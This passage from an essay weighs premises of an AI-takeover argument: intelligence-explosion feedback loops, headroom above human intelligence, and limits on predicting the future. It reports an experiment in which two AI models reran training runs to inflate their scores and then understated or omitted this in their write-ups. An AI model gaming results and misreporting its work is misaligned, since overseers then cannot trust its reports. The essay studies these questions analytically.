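With research compute fixed, a hundred times as much labour makes progress about 13 times as fast. The formula also lowers r if the historical estimates describe labour and compute growing together and only labour grows from now on. We should then multiply those estimates by 0.55, which changes the range from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.7–1.05, most of which is too low for an explosion.

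But better software also lets researchers run an experiment of a given size with less compute. If they can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many, and r returns to its original value. If experiments have to grow as fast as the best models, the chips can run no more of them than before. So r depends heavily on whether small experiments show what will work in large models.

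In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far labour can substitute for compute. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. Labour could largely substitute for compute in the first, but was of little use without more compute in the second, which allowed for the growing size of frontier models. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and that more research might improve the extrapolations, but they don't claim to know the limits of this method.

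The time needed to train each new model is a separate problem. A large training run can take three months or more, while some of the doublings in the table take days or hours. Ord calls the time from one AI to its successor the generation time. He shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large the improvement in each generation. This rules out the singularity of the mathematical model, but a thousandfold gain in a year does not need a singularity. With four training runs in the year, each would have to make the software 5.6 times as efficient, which is about what the field now achieves in a year. That is demanding but not absurd for millions of researchers. Companies could also keep improving one model after its main training run, or use more efficient methods to shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say it is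 unclear how far either approach can go.

Data could also be scarce. According to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for a machine that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have addressed this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research because an AI can often change some code, run it and measure the result. It suits biology less because the feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive. An explosion might therefore produce an AI that was extremely good at programming and AI research well before it was much better than people at biology, which is a problem for a claim that requires superiority at nearly everything.

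The last friction is work that AI cannot do. If AI did 95% of AI research instantly and humans did the remaining 5% at their usual speed, research would go 20 times as fast. If AI did 80%, it would go only five times as fast. The bottleneck may not last, since each generation of AI could take over more of the remaining work. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and colleagues in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could trigger an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But they say that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow research.

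Genewein and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable AIs will need much more compute to run. If a company doubled the efficiency of its software and then switched to a model that needed twice as much compute, it would have the same number of AI researchers as before, but they would be smarter.

### What AI contributes to AI research today

AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development with only broad direction from people, and by August it carried out 26%. At OpenAI, Patel reports, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the beginning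 of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

These figures measure how much AI the companies use. They would be the same even if most of the extra work were worthless, so we also need to know whether AI can make discoveries and whether progress has sped up.

The research group Epoch AI tested the first directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a new technique for the later stages of training. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after a correction for slower training. Sol seems to have achieved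 even this by copying existing methods. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. In a loop of self-improvement, such mistakes could compound, because each generation would build on the previous one's reports.

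Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, and they still did not fully match its results. This suggests that coming up with the idea is only part of the difficulty. But one technique is a small sample, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a more open-ended test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), giving agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article that also draws on two case studies, argues that most benchmarks miss such failures because they use narrow tasks whose success is easy to check. Patel answers that AI research itself largely consists of trying things and checking whether they work. A mathematician wants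 to understand why a theorem is true, but an AI company is content with a training recipe that works even if nobody understands why. If so, a persistent and widely read AI might make a lot of progress even if it isn't very good at choosing research questions.

The evidence on actual progress suggests the opposite of these experiments. Between August and October 2026, the independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

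Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If only software speeds up, software progress has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
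2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or roughly 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher still, perhaps about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and says that probably no amount of hiring would have had the same effect.

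If ten times the labour only doubles overall progress, the next doublings will take much more labour, which makes an explosion harder to achieve. By the logic of the second step, making software progress ten times as fast would take at least a hundred times the labour. Full automation might supply that much, since a company that now employs thousands of researchers could run the equivalent of millions. But many of those would be parallel copies, and Cotra argues that extra researchers help less than extra speed.

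The doubling is also uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and these chips also speed up research. After allowing for the chips, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. He grants that companies may have bought the extra chips because of AI's help, but the distinction matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, which would have to happen without more chips. Progress has also sped up before without AI doing most of the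 research. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

AI is probably speeding up AI research substantially now, at least at Anthropic. The experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues are consistent with this, because a tool can make experts much faster without being able to replace them. The growth model with R proportional to A applies only once AI has replaced, or nearly replaced, those experts.

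### How soon people expect it

Forecasters have tended to expect less acceleration than METR found. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July.

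Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Chan and colleagues more conservatively cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could complete AI research projects that now take months. Patel, who earlier in 2026 would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

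In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss almost exactly this premise. Erdil describes a loop of better AI and better research that runs through many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips, producing something like ten years of progress in six months. That would easily pass the thousandfold test. He gives it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support more, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear soon afterwards. Both agree that their probabilities are not hugely different and that the world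 needs a plan on either estimate.

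## How much room is there above human intelligence?

However fast a machine improves itself, it cannot exceed the best possible performance. Near-omnipotence therefore also requires premise 2, that the best possible performance is far above that of the best humans in the skills that confer power. Kelly argues that intelligence is probably finite, because temperature, space and speed are all finite as far as science knows, and asks why humans could not already be at the maximum.

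A finite limit can still be far above human ability. Nothing travels faster than light, but light is more than 20 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. How close people are to the limit depends on the task and on which limit applies.

### Speed, copying and memory

The case for large headroom starts with the differences between computers and brains. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow as computers get more powerful. A language model can already read several books in seconds and memorise far more of the internet than any person could. An AI can also move to a faster computer, while a person keeps the same brain for life.

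Copying may matter most. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade and produces one surgeon. Once an AI has learned a skill, its owner can start a thousand copies with the same skill and memories, and can restore any of them from a backup. The copies can then share what they learn. People have to put their experience into words, which loses most of it, but identical AIs can exchange complete recordings or average the changes that training makes to each copy.

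Copying helps less if the original is wrong, because a thousand copies of a mind that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it in the same way. Genewein and colleagues also note that an agent sometimes can't learn how to make decisions just from recordings of another agent's decisions.

Even Kelly accepts that there is some room above human intelligence in speed. His list of minds superior to ours begins with a humanlike mind that answers faster, which he calls "the easiest AI mind to imagine".

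### Thinking 10,000 times as fast

Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate that a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person comes from one line of arithmetic:

10^9 switches per second ÷ (100 spikes per second × 1,000 steps per spike) = 10^4

The first two numbers describe real transistors and neurons, but the third is an assumption. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supposes that hundreds of transistors represent one neuron's state and must change 1,000 times in a row during each spike, because the spike's strength depends on hundreds of interactions along its path. It describes this assumption as very generous to the brain. The figure leaves out the work of deciding whether the neuron should fire, though the website says it would be surprising if that took well over 1,000 steps in a row. If it took a million, the machine would be only ten times as fast as a person.

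The estimate also covers only the delay between steps, not the amount of hardware needed. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second, so a brain 10,000 times as fast would do 10^19 to 10^20. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 a second at the low precision that AI uses. One fast mind would therefore need 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips, all working at full capacity. Large data centres have that many, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and splitting one train of thought across so many would slow it down further.

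The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that "speed alone does not bring increased intelligence", and argues that a dog that thought faster would still not play chess. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) replies that IQ tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher, and that nobody knows what a dog could learn in thousands of years.

Extra time helps with some tasks, since a good mathematician can achieve a lot in ten years. But it helps much less if the thinker lacks an idea the task requires. Today's AI models do better with more time to think, but Genewein and colleagues say the improvement levels off fairly quickly. The estimate makes it plausible that a machine could do in hours what takes people years, but it gives no reason to expect it to have ideas that no person could have.

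### The limits of physics

Physics limits every computer, whatever program it runs. Four limits come up most often:

| Limit | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | time ≥ d/c | 67 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth |
| Landauer limit | energy ≥ kT ln 2 per erased bit | 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature |
| Bremermann's limit | speed ≤ mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for 1 kilogram |
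| Bekenstein bound | information ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 2.6 × 10^42 bits for 1 kilogram in a sphere of radius 10 centimetres |

Here d is distance, c is the speed of light, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins, m is mass, h is Planck's constant and ħ is h/2π. In the last row, R is the radius of the sphere and E is all the energy inside it, including the energy equivalent of its mass.

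The speed of light most limits a mind that is both fast and large. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth. People barely notice a delay that short, but a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could do 11 minutes' worth of human thinking in that time. If it were spread across the planet, it would work more like a group of colleagues who write to each other than like a single brain.

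The Landauer limit is the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information. At 300 kelvins, which is about room temperature, that is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

A gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, is 10^9 joules a second, enough for about 3.5 × 10^29 bit erasures a second at the Landauer limit. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and a gigawatt's worth of them would do about 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, or very roughly one for each logic gate involved, a machine at the Landauer limit could do about 250,000 times as many operations with the same power. Newer chips are more efficient, but the gap is still large. In principle, a computer could do even better by running colder or avoiding erasure.

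The brain is also well short of the limit. On the same assumption about erasure, the roughly 20 watts it runs on could support about 700 to 7,000 times as many operations as it performs by Hutter's figures. So Kelly's suggestion that we might already be at the maximum looks wrong for raw computation.

Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound are even more remote. A one-kilogram computer running at Bremermann's limit would have to use its entire mass-energy, as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb releases. Hutter thinks physics probably rules out infinite progress in finite time. But he adds that today's computers are so far from the limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would still produce a vastly different world.

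All of this concerns computation, and ability may grow much more slowly. If each noticeable gain in ability took ten times as much computation as the last, a 250,000-fold increase in computation would be enough for only five gains.

### The limits of logic and complexity

Some problems are impossible for any computer, including a superintelligent one. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. But an engineer usually needs to know only whether one particular program can run forever, and can often rewrite it to make the answer obvious. Yampolskiy points out that a machine does not have to solve such undecidable problems to qualify as superintelligent, and that solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty.

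Other problems are solvable in principle but may take too long. One example, from the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but with three billion users there are more than 10^2,200 possible groups. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Bremermann's limit since the Big Bang, could have checked fewer than 10^93 of them.

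The class NP consists of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P consists of those it can solve quickly. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. No one has proved whether P equals NP, but most complexity theorists believe it does not. If they are right, no amount of intelligence would produce a fast method that works on every instance of problems like Fortnow's.

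The difficulty is in solving every instance, and real friendships have structure that a program can use. For example, anyone with fewer than 299 friends cannot belong to the group, so the program can discard a large share of the users. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is as hard as Fortnow's problem in the worst case. Yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. Fortnow also notes that even if P equals NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use.

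A good approximation is often enough. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chess, where provably perfect play would require a search too large for even very advanced computers, but programs play superbly without one. To show that a superintelligence could not do something useful, one would have to show that even good approximations are infeasible. The researchers say that current theory is much less informative about approximations than about exact solutions, and that for many problems the only way to learn how good the approximations are may be to find them and run them.

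Cryptography is the main exception, because its designers choose problems that are hard in typical cases and that an approximate answer does not solve. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow asks what else a fast algorithm for NP problems would let anyone do that they could not already do.

### What changed in 2026

Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how uncertain the supposed limits can be. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions, each involving three variables, can all be true at once. With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. If it were true, adding some fixed number of variables would always double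 the work.

As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October with an algorithm whose running time is roughly

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of its internal Claude models had found the core of another such algorithm on October 16, without human input, in 14 million tokens (pieces of text) of output.

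For 27 years, researchers relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a supposed limit on algorithms that turned out not to exist, but this discovery makes no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and he expects the algorithm will never beat the programs engineers already use for 3-SAT.

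The second result concerns multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in today's AI. The schoolbook method takes about n^3 multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, later researchers lowered it to about 2.37, and many expected the true exponent to be 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how OpenAI's AI first lowered it to 9/4. In November, OpenAI released another AI-generated manuscript, whose main theorem is that the exponent can go no lower, and reported a computer-checked proof of the exponent. According to the manuscript, any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions when n is at least 2, even if additions aren't counted.

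For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications, and under the manuscript's bound no method can take fewer than 5 × 10^8. No designer, however intelligent, could therefore reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000. The reduction would be smaller in practice because methods with low exponents tend to have large overheads. Maier says the result would not change practical computing.

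Experts were too pessimistic about 3-SAT and too optimistic about matrices. This is a reason to be cautious about any argument that rests on an unproved limit, including arguments that P does not equal NP.

### AIXI, the best possible agent

Genewein and colleagues also describe a formal upper bound on intelligence itself. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised, has by definition the highest possible Legg–Hutter score across all computable tasks. It starts by treating every computable environment μ as a possible description of the world, with simpler ones more likely. After each observation it updates the weights by the ordinary rules of probability:

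weight of μ ∝ 2^(−K(μ)) × (probability that μ gave to the observations so far)

K(μ) is again the length of the shortest program that describes μ. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all these possible worlds. It investigates something whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by investigating, so it does not need a separate drive to explore.

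Even AIXI is not omniscient. It does best on average, not in every environment, and it has to learn which environment it is in. If 1,024 possibilities are equally likely, any agent, including AIXI, needs at least ten yes-or-no observations to identify the right one. An ideal mind would still need evidence, though it would waste less of it than we do.

AIXI is also impossible to build, because no computer can calculate its weights. Some algorithms approximate it, but the simplest need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each steady gain in performance. AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world either, because its hypotheses include only computable things and it is not computable, though later versions of the theory address this.

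The theory establishes a ceiling but gives no way to measure how far below it people are, because nobody can calculate a human's Legg–Hutter score. Even if the gap is large, it might come mostly from strange computable tasks that no one cares about.

### From noughts and crosses to the Riemann hypothesis

Noughts and crosses has no room above human play. An attentive child can always force a draw, and a superintelligence could do no better against a competent opponent. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved draughts in 2007, so programs can now play it perfectly. Chess had considerable room above the best humans, but little probably remains above the best programs, which nearly always draw when they play each other from the normal starting position.

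Some engineering tasks also have little room for improvement. Large electric motors already turn more than 95% of their electrical energy into motion, so nobody will ever make one that is 10% more efficient. The energy efficiency of computing hardware, by contrast, might improve more than a hundred-thousandfold before it reached the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. No one can do better than chance at guessing the toss of a fair coin, and forecasting in general may have less room for improvement than people expect.

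Mathematics turned out to have a lot of room above human intelligence. Fortnow writes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems in October 2026. They included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Fortnow judged that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

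The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports figures from OpenAI in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026). By late November the collection covered 375 families of results, about 42% of them with computer-checked proofs of the main claims. Each family had taken an average of only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. But OpenAI had given its models about 4,000 problems, so they had failed on roughly nine in ten.

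The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

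These results answer Kelly's question for mathematics. People were not at the maximum, and machines could find proofs that generations of experts had missed. The results are weaker evidence about strategy or persuasion. A computer can check each attempt at a proof quickly and easily, but a general planning a war gets no such feedback. So mathematics is probably one of the tasks where headroom is easiest to exploit, and premise 2 requires headroom in tasks that are much harder to practise.

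### Could AI run out of human concepts?

People invented the concepts that today's models use, such as force, gene and prime number. Starting with these concepts might also help AI excel at mathematics, but depending on them could limit it in other fields. Genewein and colleagues call this worry the "abstraction barrier". One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts, because this requires an agent with experience of the physical world to connect symbols to reality. If so, an AI might recombine human ideas with superhuman speed and memory but not go beyond them.

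In one thought experiment, a model has as much training text as a modern one, but all of it is from before Newton. Such a model seems highly unlikely to work out general relativity without calculus or a concept of universal gravitation. But the comparison is unfair to the model, because no person got from medieval texts to general relativity by reading either. It took many generations of scientists and centuries of new measurements. A fairer test would give the model a telescope and let it accumulate results.

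Genewein and colleagues report another argument, from Neil Lawrence, for expecting machines to be worse than people at forming concepts. People take in and pass on information slowly, so they have to summarise the world in a few powerful ideas. A machine that can transmit everything may have less need to summarise.

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence against the barrier. The proof about matrices assigns mathematical objects a "price" that behaves like a distance, and introduces new constructions called "sphere tensors". Maier describes this part as long and new. In the work on 3-SAT, Anthropic's model found the central idea with no human input.

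The Riemann proof is harder to interpret. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This sounds like collaboration between two mathematicians, so we cannot tell how far Claude would have got alone. No one has yet turned the proof into a readable explanation, either. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof might contain a deep new idea or just an enormous number of familiar steps.

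Fortnow still thinks P versus NP needs techniques that AI will not invent on its own. He compares pointing language models at the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. A commenter replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months, and that people have eventually solved many problems that once seemed hopeless. Fortnow's own record supports the commenter. In 2022 he dreamed of an AI that could fill in the details of his proofs, and he admits he did not imagine that within five years AI would find the proofs itself.

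None of this directly refutes Lerchner's argument, because a mathematician can define a new object and test its usefulness without observing the world, whereas a new concept in biology or physics has to fit measurements that must be made first. Genewein and colleagues point out that large groups of AIs could still surpass human organisations even if no single AI got past the barrier. But they say that if further progress required new concepts drawn from raw data, intelligence might grow only as fast as experiments allowed, however fast the machines could think.

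## How much of the future could it predict?

Choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome seems to require knowing what each possible action would lead to. Premise 3 therefore requires forecasts of people, markets and physical systems that are accurate enough for long plans to work. The best-known reason to think such forecasts are possible comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, whom Heninger and Johnson quote. In 1814 he wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and that could analyse all of this data.

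A superintelligence might know the laws of physics very well and be extremely good at calculation. But to predict the future it would also have to measure the present state of the world, and every instrument has limited precision. How much this limits its predictions depends on whether small measurement errors grow over time, and how fast.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors of measurement grow exponentially. If a forecaster's error is δ₀ now, then after a time t it is

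δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(kt)

where k is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/k) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Better instruments reduce δ₀, but the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. Suppose errors double every two days, so that k is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then extends the horizon by ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days, and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about 40 days. Thinking harder does not change k, because k is a property of the system being predicted.

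If k is small, errors grow slowly and forecasts can stay accurate for a very long time. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors in them take millions of years to grow, so astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead. Even a near-perfect measurement soon becomes useless for prediction when k is large. If errors double every second, an error the width of an atom grows to a metre in about 33 doublings, or about half a minute. Heninger and Johnson point out that quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, so better instruments could not extend such a forecast much further.

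The 20-day figure is too generous for real weather, because small errors double faster than large ones. A gust changes within minutes, while a storm system takes days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could make the horizon finite however good the instruments were. Suppose that the last doubling before a forecast fails takes two days, and that each earlier doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one after it. A forecaster whose error starts five doublings below the tolerable size gets a horizon of 6.1 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ten doublings, which extend the horizon by only 1.8 days. Even infinitely many doublings would not extend it beyond eight days.

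After about ten days, local historical averages predict the weather better than simulations do, according to Heninger and Johnson. Ten days is not a hard limit. Google DeepMind's GenCast, an AI model from 2024, beat the leading conventional system at forecasts up to 15 days ahead. But short-range forecasts have improved only steadily while computers have become exponentially faster. Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because each extra day is exponentially harder to predict.

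Chaos limits detailed forecasts more than general ones. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could predict such statistics better than people can. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

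### Chaos in the brain

Human behaviour might also be chaotic. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in living sense organs can each behave either chaotically or non-chaotically. They say it is unknown whether the whole brain is mostly chaotic, or whether some stable level of organisation stops tiny errors from growing until they affect behaviour. They still think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely over the long term.

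Unpredictable activity in individual neurons could plausibly prevent a superintelligence from predicting the exact words someone will say next Thursday. It is less likely to prevent it from predicting the things a planner would usually want to know, such as whether a commuter will catch the usual train, because brains have to produce reliable behaviour whatever individual neurons do. A seller can also sell a car without foreseeing the customer's every thought.

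### Predicting lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes a competition based on the Fragile Families study, which has followed American children born around 2000. The 160 teams received almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers gave them the outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes they had not seen.

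The best predictions of grades and hardship had only about 20% less squared error than guessing the average every time. For the other four outcomes, the best predictions had about 5% less. A simple statistical model using four variables chosen by a researcher who knew the field did almost as well as the best entries.

This doesn't establish a limit for a superintelligence. About 2,000 families is a small sample, and a machine with millions of people's messages and bank records would know much more about each of them. But the teams' extra sophistication improved their predictions very little on the data they had, which suggests that a cleverer analyst would have needed better data too. Some causes, such as a factory closure four years later, also did not exist yet when the children were nine. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, a 2025 paper on training AI forecasters, accepts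 that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are but says we do not yet know where it is.

### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasts of public events allow a direct comparison between AI and the best humans. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments between AI forecasting programs, or bots, and professional forecasters. In spring 2026 it compared a team of ten leading bots, out of 173 entrants, with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. The bots could not see the professionals' answers.

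On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 therefore means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
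|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are small enough to be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster de Neufville considers language models close to the best humans on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He works with a company that makes forecasting AI.

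ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate track records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. This was slightly earlier than the projection of around late 2026 cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). But the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate statistically to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

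On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so it is hard to know how much of the forecasting an AI does itself. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and that none, human or AI, demonstrably beat it after a correction for running so many tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than the 50 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

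More capable agents can do better than that without a market price to copy. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions as of July 1, 2026. The agents could search for anything published before that date, except on known prediction-market sites. On the 54 questions that matched a market, the leading agents were about as accurate as the market.

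Matching the market's accuracy still left most of the uncertainty. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Across all 287 questions, the best agent's error was only about 31% lower than that. On 76 questions, the models did worse on average than if they had always forecast 50%, whether or not they could search. In one case, the agents followed the consensus of published box-office forecasts, all of which had overestimated a film's opening.

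People who write forecasting questions choose events whose outcomes are in doubt, so these scores do not imply that most of the future is unpredictable. Two seasons of near-ties between AI, experts and markets are also too few to tell whether all three are close to the limit of what public information can reveal, or whether AI is passing through the human level on its way up, as it did in chess.

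Premise 3 also requires a machine to forecast how the world would react to its own actions. Most questions in these tests are about events that the forecaster has no part in. A machine that did something unprecedented would have fewer past cases to learn from, and people would be trying to anticipate its actions.

### Does intelligence help less over long periods?

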